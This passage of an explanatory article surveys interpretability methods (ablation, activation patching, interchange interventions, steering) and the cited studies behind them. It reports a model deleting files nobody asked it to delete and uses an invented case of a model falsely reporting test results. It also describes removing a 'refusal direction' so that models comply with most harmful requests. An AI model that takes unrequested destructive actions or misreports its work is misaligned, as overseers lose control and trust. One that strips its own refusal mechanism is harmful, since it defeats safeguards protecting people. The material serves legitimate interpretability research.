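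Two studies from late 2026 compare probes with ablations in larger models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with the weights of an existing truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common.

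Ablating features that were high in both rankings changed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Ablating features that were high only in the probe's ranking changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The larger effect of the shared features was partly to be expected, because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated influence on the answer. The gap was smaller when they ranked features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other half: the shared features changed 12% of the answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Still, a feature's weight in an accurate probe was a poor guide to its effect on the model.

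Zhang and colleagues tested whether models trained on both images and text use vision-related representations even when a problem contains only text, such as following directions around a grid described in words. In each model, they computed a direction from the difference between the average activations for text and for images, then removed that direction. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy on the grid navigation task fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect.

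The results were mixed for BAGEL, which has separate pathways for interpreting and generating images, both feeding the same language model. Partly removing the direction from the generation pathway reduced accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on logic tasks. The corresponding direction from the interpretation pathway was also informative (73% probe accuracy), but removing it did not harm spatial tasks more than logic tasks. Removing a larger subspace of 16 directions reduced accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on logic tasks.

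The interpretation pathway therefore carried readable spatial information, but none of these ablations selectively affected spatial reasoning. BAGEL might still use the information in a form so mixed with other information that no simple projection can separate them.

### Why a null result does not rule out involvement

Completely ablating one component can leave a model's output unchanged if another component is enough to produce the same output. Suppose the model writes "passed" if a score is above zero and "failed" otherwise. Components A and B each add 3 to the score, and the rest of the network adds −2. Removing A lowers the score from 4 to 1, so the model still writes "passed". In another version of the network, B is a backup that adds 3 only when A's contribution is missing, so the score is 1 whether or not A is removed.

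| Component removed | Score if A and B are both active | Score if B is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 ("passed") | 1 ("passed") |
| A | 1 ("passed") | 1 ("passed") |
| B | 1 ("passed") | 1 ("passed") |
| A and B | −2 ("failed") | −2 ("failed") |

An experimenter who removes one component at a time and looks only at the word would conclude that neither component matters. If both are active, which philosophers call overdetermination, removing A lowers the score from 4 to 1, so the experimenter could tell from the score that A did something. If B is a backup, removing A leaves even the score unchanged, although A supplied all 3 points in the original run and B supplied none. In either network, removing both components shows that the word depends on them. To tell the two networks apart, the experimenter must also measure what B contributes before and after removing A.

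Backups of this kind exist in real models. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which mixes information from earlier positions in its own way. Researchers studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". When they ablated heads that normally supply the name, other heads supplied it instead. They called these backup heads and suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network.

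McGrath and colleagues found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer, they measured how much its output directly added to the score of the model's answer. Then they ablated the layer and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the ablation lowered the score by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though it could also have disrupted later layers.

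"The Hydra Effect" found that when one layer of a language model was removed, later layers partly compensated. A later attention layer often added more to the leading answer's score, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, where the effect was strongest, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss. Removing a layer that had added 10 points to the score would therefore lower it by only about 3. At layer 23 of 32, the compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers' contributions changed.

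Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single heads in several families of models and on ordinary text. The repair was partial and very uneven. For the same head, later components made up for almost none of the loss on some words and overcorrected on others. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling rather than from backup by other components. Before a model scores the possible next tokens, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions become larger. With zero ablation, this rescaling could even raise the correct word's score, even though the removed head had supported that word.

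Some apparent repair may also come from corrections that layers make in every run. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between the two updates was about −0.2, and the reversal was stronger when the earlier update was larger. If an experimenter removes the earlier update, the next layer has less to reverse, so the net loss is smaller even if no other component takes over the missing function.

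These mechanisms are a reason to ablate likely substitutes together. In Emu3, another of their models, Zhang and colleagues found an early and a late group of layers where removing the direction hurt nearly the same tasks. They suspected that the two groups held copies of the same information, and for their main result they ablated the direction at an early layer and the last layer together. Trying every pair of components is rarely practical, because a thousand components form almost 500,000 pairs. Ablating pairs may also not be enough, since a function may have more than one backup.

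### The LIP and MT experiments

Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute about monkeys' brains. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) trained monkeys to judge which way a pattern was moving and answer by looking at one of two targets. They recorded neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), whose activity seems to follow a decision as it forms, and in the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion. Even when the pattern was the same, LIP activity predicted the monkey's choice fairly well, with an average score of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. For MT activity, the score was only 0.54.

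The researchers then silenced each area with a drug. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP, the area with the more informative signal, reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant. The neurons in LIP did fall silent, and the drug shifted the monkeys' choices in another task, where they could look at either target freely.

Other areas might have compensated for LIP. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found no change in performance within or across sessions. To limit help from the other half of the brain, they also placed both targets on the side of the visual field that the silenced LIP normally covers, and again saw no clear effect.

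Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, disagreed with Katz and colleagues after silencing about 1.5 times as much tissue in four monkeys. In the first 100 trials, the monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. This bias faded and was nearly gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In three monkeys, it also weakened from one session to the next. The researchers suspect that Katz and colleagues silenced too few of the relevant neurons, which would produce a weaker effect and allow faster compensation. They conclude that neurons can play a causal role in a decision without being necessary for it.

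Their result is good evidence that LIP can influence such decisions, but it does not restore the view that LIP computes them. The main effect was a bias toward one side, and the effects on sensitivity were inconsistent. More recent recordings also suggest that some of LIP's decision signals come from other brain areas. In *Frontal Eye Field Leads a Distributed Oculomotor Circuit for Abstract Categorical Decisions*, Zhu, Shirhatti and colleagues (2026) used a different task and found that the frontal eye field represented the category of a moving pattern before LIP did, and that silencing the frontal eye field impaired the monkeys' decisions.

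Jeurissen and colleagues could detect compensation because the monkeys took many trials to compensate. A language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation experiment, but its later layers can compensate within the same run. No early period shows the full effect, so researchers have to look for compensation in the later layers.

### General damage and misleading changes

A large effect can also mislead, because removing enough of any network's activations will harm almost everything it does. One of Jiang's tasks was to track how deeply brackets were nested. The networks lost 31% to 64% of their accuracy above chance when Jiang removed 100 random directions from layers with 128 dimensions. A large drop after removing that many of the probe's directions is therefore weak evidence about bracket depth in particular. The comparison was much clearer with 32 directions, where a transformer lost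 83% of its accuracy above chance when Jiang removed the probe's directions and 4% when the directions were random.

Random directions can be too easy a comparison, because removing most of them barely changes the activation. Zhang and colleagues therefore also chose random directions that removed as much from Chameleon's activations as the vision-related direction did. Removing these did not harm performance on spatial tasks more than on logic tasks.

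Tests on unrelated tasks can show that a representation's label is too narrow. The ablation in BAGEL's generation pathway clearly removed more than spatial information at the strength tested, because it also reduced accuracy by 53.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and by 25.2 points on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Its effect had seemed specific to spatial reasoning when compared with its effect on simple logic tasks.

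Erasing a property can also remove others that tend to occur with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels for the erased property and retrained only its final prediction step. Word accuracy recovered completely for the 12 parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing the relations had also removed other useful information.

Ablation may also produce activations unlike any the network normally computes. Later layers never learned to handle them, so the behavior may change because the input is strange rather than because a particular concept was lost. Tiwari and colleagues took several precautions against this. Their ablation removed only 5.7% of the activation's length on average, and the model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

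Even when a model's answers remain valid, an ablation can change them by biasing the model toward one answer. In a test on 800 statements, the ablation changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 in the other direction. It did not make the model more accurate, so the features affected its answers without controlling whether it told the truth. Similarly, if ablating the "deception" feature leads a model to report more failed tests, researchers should repeat the ablation on tasks where every test passed. If the model reports failures there too, the ablation has biased it toward reporting failures rather than made it more honest.

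## What swapping activations between runs shows

Ablation shows what a model does without a representation. Activation patching can also show what the model does when the representation takes the value it had in another run, so researchers can predict which answer the model will switch to, not just that its answer will change.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Suppose researchers want to know whether a certain MLP layer supplies this fact. They choose a second prompt, "The Louvre is in", which differs only in the landmark. With invented numbers, the experiment then has three steps:

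1. In the clean run, they give the model the Colosseum prompt and save the layer's output. The score for "Rome" is 5 points higher than the score for "Paris".
2. In the altered run, they give it the Louvre prompt. The score for "Rome" is now 3 points lower.
3. They run the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite the layer's output with the saved one and let the later layers respond. "Rome" is now 3 points ahead.

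If $d$ is the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris", the normalized recovery is

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{altered}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{altered}}} = \frac{3 - (-3)}{5 - (-3)} = 0.75.$$

The swap has moved the model three quarters of the way from its answer for the Louvre to its answer for the Colosseum.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a swap can only trace what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here ask for a place, so the experiment cannot find the parts of the model that determine that the answer is a place. Swapping between the Colosseum prompt and an Italian version of it would instead trace where the model represents the language. They also warn that damage can look like recovery. If a swap broke the model so that "Rome" and "Paris" got equal scores, $d$ would rise from −3 to 0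 and $R$ would be 0.375, even though the swap carried no information about Rome. Checking the two scores separately reveals this.

### Restoring and disrupting

Denoising copies clean activations into the altered run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the original behavior. Noising copies altered activations into the clean run to test whether the clean ones are necessary to maintain that behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree. If component C needs the right signals from both A and B to produce the right answer (an AND arrangement), noising A alone breaks the behavior, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it. If either signal is enough (an OR arrangement), denoising A alone restores the behavior, but noising A alone doesn't break it.

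| Swap | AND arrangement | OR arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A or B alone | The answer stays wrong. | The answer becomes right. |
| Disrupt A or B alone | The answer becomes wrong. | The answer stays right. |

Researchers who only restored components would miss both A and B in the AND arrangement. Those who only disrupted components would miss both in the OR arrangement, for the same reason that ablation can miss redundant components.

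Sufficiency is also a weaker finding than it sounds, because a late component can pass the test by using results that earlier components computed. In another of their examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value already reflects the information the head copied.

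### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis divides the effect of changing an input into an indirect effect, which passes through a chosen component, and a direct effect, which goes around it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, cites a 2020 study that used this approach to trace gender bias through a transformer's layers. Let $d(x, m)$ be the score difference when the model runs on prompt $x$ but the component keeps its value from prompt $m$. With $c$ for the clean prompt and $a$ for the altered one,

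$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= d(c,c) - d(a,a),\\
\text{indirect effect} &= d(a,c) - d(a,a),\\
\text{direct effect} &= d(c,a) - d(a,a).
\end{aligned}$$

Normalized recovery is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the Colosseum example, this is 6/8, or 75%. If disrupting the layer in the clean run lowers the difference from 5 to 1, the direct effect is $1 - (-3) = 4$. The direct and indirect effects then add up to 10, which is more than the total effect of 8, because the layer and the rest of the network can partly stand in for each other, as in the OR arrangement. In the AND arrangement, the direct and indirect effects of A would both be zero even though the total effect is not. A recovery of 75% therefore does not mean that the rest of the network was responsible for the other 25%.

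Recovery can exceed 100%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) swapped the activations at two words of a movie review, an adjective and a verb, in the small model Pythia-410m. In two of the model's layers, this moved the output about 20% further than replacing the whole review did.

If swapping component A's activations changes the output, A may act through a later component B, or it may act on the output directly while B takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching whole components does not distinguish these two cases, but path patching can, because it lets the swap affect only one chosen later component, or only the output, and keeps everything else as it was.

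### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Plain patching can show that a component carries information that differs between two prompts and affects the answer, but it can't show what that information is. An interchange intervention tests a specific hypothesis about what the component represents. Researchers write down a simple algorithm with a named intermediate variable, use it to predict the result of each swap, and compare the predictions with what the network does.

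Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. The base input is (1, 2, 3), with the answer 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 9), with the answer 18. If the hypothesized algorithm runs on the base input but takes $S$ from the source, it returns $9 + 3 = 12$. To test the hypothesis, researchers run the network on the base input but replace the part of the activations that they think holds $S$ with the same part from the source run. An output of 12 is good evidence for the hypothesis, because ignoring the swap would give 6 and copying the source's answer would give 18.

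The variable $S$ is aligned with a part of the network if the network and the algorithm agree after every such swap. Researchers then call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Agreement is rarely perfect, so they report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base–source pairs on which the two agree:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of pairs where network output} = \text{algorithm output}}{\text{number of pairs tested}}.$$

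*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* gives an example small enough to test all 16 ordered pairs of inputs. For a language model, researchers have to choose a sample of pairs, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to test. The choice affects the score. For example, if a two-valued variable has the same value in the base and source inputs for half of the pairs, a swap that does nothing can score 50%.

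A variable may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore trains a direction or subspace so that swapping it produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the swap changes the base activation $h_b$ to

$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v,$$

where $h_s$ is the source activation.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) used DAS to study how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink, where the answer is the name that has appeared only once. One algorithm for this task records whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the other name. DAS found a direction for this position in the residual stream, and swapping activations along it made the model choose the wrong name in 74.8% of pairs. Heads known to detect the repeated name write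 to this direction, and it is close to the direction that most affects the heads that copy the answer (cosine similarity 0.78). Together, these results are much better evidence that GPT-2 Small uses name position than the change in its answers alone.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues also found that DAS can produce the predicted output through a route the network does not normally use. They show this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its hidden activations are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so the output comes entirely from the third. The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

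If the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we swap along the direction halfway between the first two activations, the base activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although the swap didn't change the working activation. The swap turned on the second activation because the first differed between the two runs.

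They report the same pattern in one of GPT-2's MLP layers. The percentages below are the average reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Residual stream | MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 46.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 13.5% |
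| The whole activation | 123.6% | −8% |

In the MLP layer, the disconnected part is what the layer's output weights ignore. Removing it eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, the disconnected part was defined using the copying heads, and removing it made little difference.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such results illusions. They apply the same test to the tiny network's third activation, which produces its output. Removing the activation's disconnected part lowers the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the test would also reject the correct answer. They also note that swapping the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of pairs, which they interpret as a failure to find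 anything. In their earlier work on Alpaca, a larger language model, interchange accuracy was around 85%.

Makelov and colleagues had argued that accuracy is too strict a measure for one component, because several components contribute to the same answer and three such shifts would change it. The result for the whole MLP layer does not depend on the disconnected-part test, which Wu and colleagues rightly consider unreliable on its own. Swapping the whole layer transferred everything it had computed from the source sentence, and this did not move the model toward the wrong name. The MLP direction is therefore poor evidence about what GPT-2 normally does with name position, though it shows something GPT-2 can be made to do.

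### Comparing a learned direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz turn this comparison into a general check. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output score, which gives the direction in which the score rises fastest. For small changes, swapping the whole activation changes the score by $w \cdot \Delta$, while swapping only a direction $v$ of length 1 changes it by

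$$(w \cdot v)(v \cdot \Delta).$$

If the activations in two runs differ by $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and the output is the dot product of the activation with $w = (1, 1)$, swapping the whole activation has an effect of 1, but swapping only the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of about 1.21. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, swapping the whole activation has no effect and swapping the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, as with a dormant pathway. A learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation without isolating the variable any better, since it only has to leave out changes that would have reduced the effect.

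They tested 14 models of up to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. In 1,124 cases, swapping along some direction could have a larger effect than that. DAS with its usual training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects, found such a direction in 1,096 of them. Its effect was typically 1.6 to 3 times that of replacing the input, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, it typically came within about 3%, so most of the excess came from the objective.

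In six smaller models, swapping only the subspace found by distributed alignment search (DAS) had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, the DAS swap changed the output even though swapping the whole activation showed no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small.

These results matter for benchmarks. CausalGym ranks methods by effect size, and DAS typically scores two to three times as high on it as swapping the whole activation does. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark, mostly uses interchange accuracy, which is capped at 100% and so can hide an excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a method that beats DAS on such a benchmark may find variables more precisely or only produce a larger excess.

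Directions computed from differences between averages, like the refusal direction, are less prone to this problem because nobody trains them to produce a large effect. In theory, under some simplifying assumptions, swapping such a direction has about the same effect as swapping the whole activation. The experiments did not cover ablation, steering or chat models, though.

### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

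DAS looks for variables in linear subspaces, but a network may store some information nonlinearly. Researchers could search for that information with a more flexible alignment map, a reversible function that transforms the activations before the swap and converts them back afterwards. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so the map itself can compute the algorithm's variables and produce activations that lead to the required output.

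Flexible maps trained on language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy, even though those models cannot do the Mary and John task. This is the same problem as a powerful probe learning a task that the network never learned. As a model's training progressed, however, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy, so success with a simple map may still be informative.

Even a linear map can make a false hypothesis pass a swapping test. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine testing whether an English model uses "is" after "the man next to the counter" and "are" after "the woman next to the counter". No competent model follows this rule, but its activations may contain one direction that separates men from women and another that switches verbs between singular and plural. A map that combines the two can make the verb follow the subject's gender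 after a swap, so the false rule passes. Unlike a dormant pathway, the verb direction is active in normal runs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in real models when they tested grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than those in standard DAS.

A natural control is to run the same search for an algorithm the model clearly does not follow. If the hypothesized algorithm reaches 95% accuracy and the control algorithm reaches 90%, the 95% is weak evidence that the model uses the hypothesized one. The evidence is much stronger if the control algorithm does no better than a swap that has no effect.

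### Several explanations of one network

A network can also match several sensible algorithms at once, a conclusion that Sutter, Minder and colleagues attribute to 2025 work by Méloux and others. In the addition example, suppose the network stores $(a, b, c)$ and adds all three numbers in its last step. Swapping the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from the source input (4, 5, 9) into the base input (1, 2, 3) changes the stored numbers to (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12, as if the network had first computed $a + b$. Swapping $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead changes them to (1, 6.5, 7.5), and the output is 15, as if it had first computed $b + c$. Both algorithms would score 100% across all pairs of inputs, although the network computes neither sum as a separate step.

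Circuits, meaning sets of components that together produce a behavior, are not always unique either. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a common way to find them. Researchers start at the output, patch each incoming connection, keep the ones that matter, and repeat this for the components those connections come from. In the OR arrangement, A and C form a circuit that can restore the right answer, and so do B and C. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest circuit. Restoring a behavior with one circuit also does not rule out other circuits that could produce it.

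### Localizing a fact and editing it

Researchers have used activation patching to find which layers store a fact and then edited the weights of those layers to change it. For example, an edit might make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. However, Hase and others found in 2023 that such edits can also work in layers where patching suggests the fact is not stored.

A possible explanation from Makelov and colleagues is that an edit can create a new route to the false answer without changing where the model stores the true one. The edits add a simple matrix to an MLP layer's output weights, and changing the layer's activations along one direction can often approximate their effect. When the researchers removed the part of this direction that the original output weights ignore, the approximate edits almost completely stopped working.

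Patching may therefore have located the fact correctly even if it poorly predicts where an edit will work. Likewise, if editing one layer stops a model from making false reports, that does not show that the reports came from that layer.

### The level of claim that patching supports

A well-controlled patching result supports the claim that a representation affects behavior on the kinds of prompt pairs researchers tested. For a learned direction, the controls should include new pairs, a swap of the whole activation at the same place, and a search for a rule the model does not follow. Interchange interventions can also support a claim about what the representation encodes, if the pairs distinguish between competing labels for it.

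In the invented case of the false test report, researchers could tell the model either to report the test log honestly or to lie about it. A lying model reports "passed" for a failed test and "failed" for a passed one. They could then swap the "deception" feature between runs, with different predictions depending on what the feature holds:

| Base run | Source run | If it holds deception | If it holds failed tests | If it holds the answer |
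|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed test, honest | Failed test, lying | "passed" | "failed" | "passed" |
| Passed test, honest | Failed test, lying | "failed" | "failed" | "passed" |

The first pair distinguishes deception from failed tests, and the second distinguishes deception from a copied answer. If the model reliably wrote "passed" after the first swap and "failed" after the second on new logs, neither rival label could explain the results. But the feature might still represent the instruction to lie. To find out whether the feature has the same role when the model lies without being told to, researchers would need to use source runs in which the model made unprompted false reports.

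## What steering a model shows

In steering, the experimenter chooses how strongly to change a representation and can push it further than any ordinary prompt does, whereas activation patching uses values from a real run. If adding a direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, the experimenter can use that direction to control refusal. This does not establish natural use, in which the model relies on the direction when it refuses without any interference.

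A sleeping pill can put people to sleep, but people who fall asleep without one have none of the drug in their blood. The pill may still help explain ordinary sleep, because it might act on a part of the brain that also causes ordinary sleep. To find out, researchers would have to study that part of the brain in people who have not taken the pill.

### Building a steering vector and choosing a dose

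Researchers usually build a steering vector like the refusal direction, by subtracting the average activations for two sets of prompts, one that brings out the behavior and one that doesn't. They then scale it to a chosen strength $\alpha$ and add it while the model runs:

$$v = \text{mean activation (behavior)} - \text{mean activation (no behavior)}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

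In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) built vectors this way for 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, from talking like a pirate to manipulating users. For each behavior, they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for neutral or opposite behavior, then combined each prompt with 20 questions.

Steering strengths are hard to compare between studies because researchers use different units. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) sets $\alpha$ to a chosen multiple $c$ of the average length of the activations in the set without the behavior. Even a small $c$ can add much more than the natural difference between activations with and without the behavior. In the invented case of the false test report, the projection onto the "deception" direction was about 10 in truthful reports and 12 in false ones. If activations have an average length of 100, steering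 with $c = 0.1$ adds 10 units, which raises the projection for a truthful report to about 20. Matching the natural difference of about 2 units would take only $c = 0.02$.

### Reading a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots how strongly or how often the behavior appears against $\alpha$. It shows where the behavior starts to change, whether negative strengths have the opposite effect, and where the output begins to break down. Bas and Novak found that the behavior usually followed an inverted U, rising at low strengths and falling at higher ones, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. Relevance averaged 44 out of 100 across all trials, compared with about 80 when they prompted for the behavior instead. A behavior that appears only at strengths where the answers no longer make sense reveals little about what the direction does at normal levels.

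Steering may change a model's output partly because adding any direction disturbs the model. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) describes steering the model OLMo toward or away from output in a category labeled SOCIAL. Steering with a random direction lowered the share of such output by 6.6 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.8 at a strength of 32. Compared with the random direction, adding the probe's direction raised the share by 23.7 and 33.9 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 17.8 and 24.9. The probe's direction clearly had a larger effect, but a single random direction cannot show how much the effects of random directions vary.

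A random direction may also be too weak a control, because it may not resemble the ways activations normally vary. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter control by shuffling the labels on the training examples and then subtracting the averages as usual. This gives a vector built from the same activations but without the concept.

Researchers also need to measure the behavior independently of the vector. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports steering with vectors for 53 mathematical concepts. The researchers then ran the model on its own output without steering and measured how far the new activations extended along each vector. In the larger of two models, this measure moved in the intended direction for 48 concepts, but the text changed much less. A researcher who relied on this measure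 alone would have overestimated how much steering changed the text.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction could both produce and prevent refusal in every model they tested. To produce refusal, they added a vector in that direction at one layer while the models responded to 100 harmless instructions. They did not scale the vector up, so its length was the average distance between harmless and harmful requests. To prevent refusal, they removed the direction at every layer and position while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions.

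"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" concludes that one direction in a model's activations is necessary and sufficient for refusal. The evidence is stronger than it would be from adding the direction alone, because the experiments also removed it. But the direction may represent harm rather than refusal. If adding it made requests look harmful to the model, that would also explain why Gemma 7B called yoga dangerous.

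Removing the direction also did not always end refusal. In a further experiment, Arditi and colleagues changed the weights so that no component could write along the direction, then tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests. Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of them without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), but only 22.6% with its default one. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference (79.2% with it and 74.8% without). Llama-2 may therefore have another way of refusing that depends on the system prompt, in which case the direction is necessary only under some conditions.

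### Reliability, and comparisons with prompting

Many steering vectors are less dependable. Also in 2024, Tan and others found that steering worked well for some behaviors and not for others, even when they tried every layer and many strengths. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) describes vectors that worked on average but had the opposite effect on 3% to 50% of inputs, depending on the model, dataset and layer.

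Torop and colleagues also found directions that detect a behavior but consistently reduce it when added. They studied the outputs of single attention heads in three models. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one direction distinguished wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favor wealth-seeking answers less. They had searched for such directions, so the examples do not show how common they are. However, they also developed a way to predict, from the responses of later heads, which directions have this reversed effect. Flipping those directions improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 tests. A direction may therefore detect a behavior well without showing whether adding it will increase or reduce that behavior.

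AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, compares steering with asking for a concept in the prompt. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept ($C$), how well it addresses the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean,

$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or 0 if any rating is 0. An answer that is full of the concept but ignores the question therefore scores nothing.

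Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and added measures of side effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. None of the methods that steer activations expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did without also causing more side effects. Some results for 50 concepts in the smaller model illustrate the trade-off:

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance |
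|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A-PSR, a learned method | 1.31 | 0.48 |

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that its method, A-PSR, beats prompting on AxBench's own score, though it makes the smaller model's outputs noticeably less relevant.

Steering sometimes works better than prompting. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested a method that filters unrelated variation out of a steering vector. In Gemma-2-9B, the method scored lower than prompting on AxBench (0.84 against 1.03) but higher on personality (82 against 70), emotion (89 against 77) and truthfulness (92 against 72). Bas and Novak found that steering was slightly better than prompting for personality traits but much worse for impersonating public figures (51 against 89), which requires knowledge that a single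 vector may not supply.

These comparisons mostly concern how well each method controls behavior, but they also provide evidence about how the model normally uses the representation. A prompt changes behavior through the model's ordinary input, text. If steering produces the same behavior but does more damage, the vector probably changes things that the model does not change when it responds to a prompt.

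### Emotion vectors in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes steering experiments on destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody asked the model to delete. The researchers cut off real programming sessions just before a destructive action. They then had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue the sessions many times while they steered it using emotion and persona vectors. They had built the emotion vectors from stories about characters who felt each emotion, and the persona vectors from models prompted to act with different personalities.

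Steering with vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model less likely to stop and think, and more likely to take a destructive action. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects, as did those for the personas "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical". The researchers found the emotion results somewhat unexpected. They suspect that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately, while negative ones push it to stop and consider the risks.

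Anthropic reports each effect as the rate with the vector added minus the rate with it subtracted, so readers can't tell whether adding the vector raised the rate, subtracting it lowered the rate, or both. The system card doesn't give the steering strength for these runs or mention random vectors. In another experiment, on suppressing evaluation awareness, the controls included a vector built from sentences about a train arriving and a train leaving. Still, a general disturbance of the model is unlikely to explain the effects. Any disturbance that addition and subtraction caused equally would cancel out in the difference, and it would not explain why positive and negative emotions had opposite effects. But the researchers chose these groups from a large panel of candidates because their effects were reliable, so selection may account for part of the effects' size.

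The researchers also examined sessions without steering. Positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before turns in otherwise similar sessions where the model stopped to think, while negative emotion vectors and the vectors for careful personas were less active. This matches the steering results and is better evidence than steering alone that the model uses these vectors naturally, but it is still a correlation. A task that looked easy might make the "relaxed" vector more active and also lead the model to skip thinking. To test this, researchers could set the vector's activity before a destructive action to its level in a similar harmless session.

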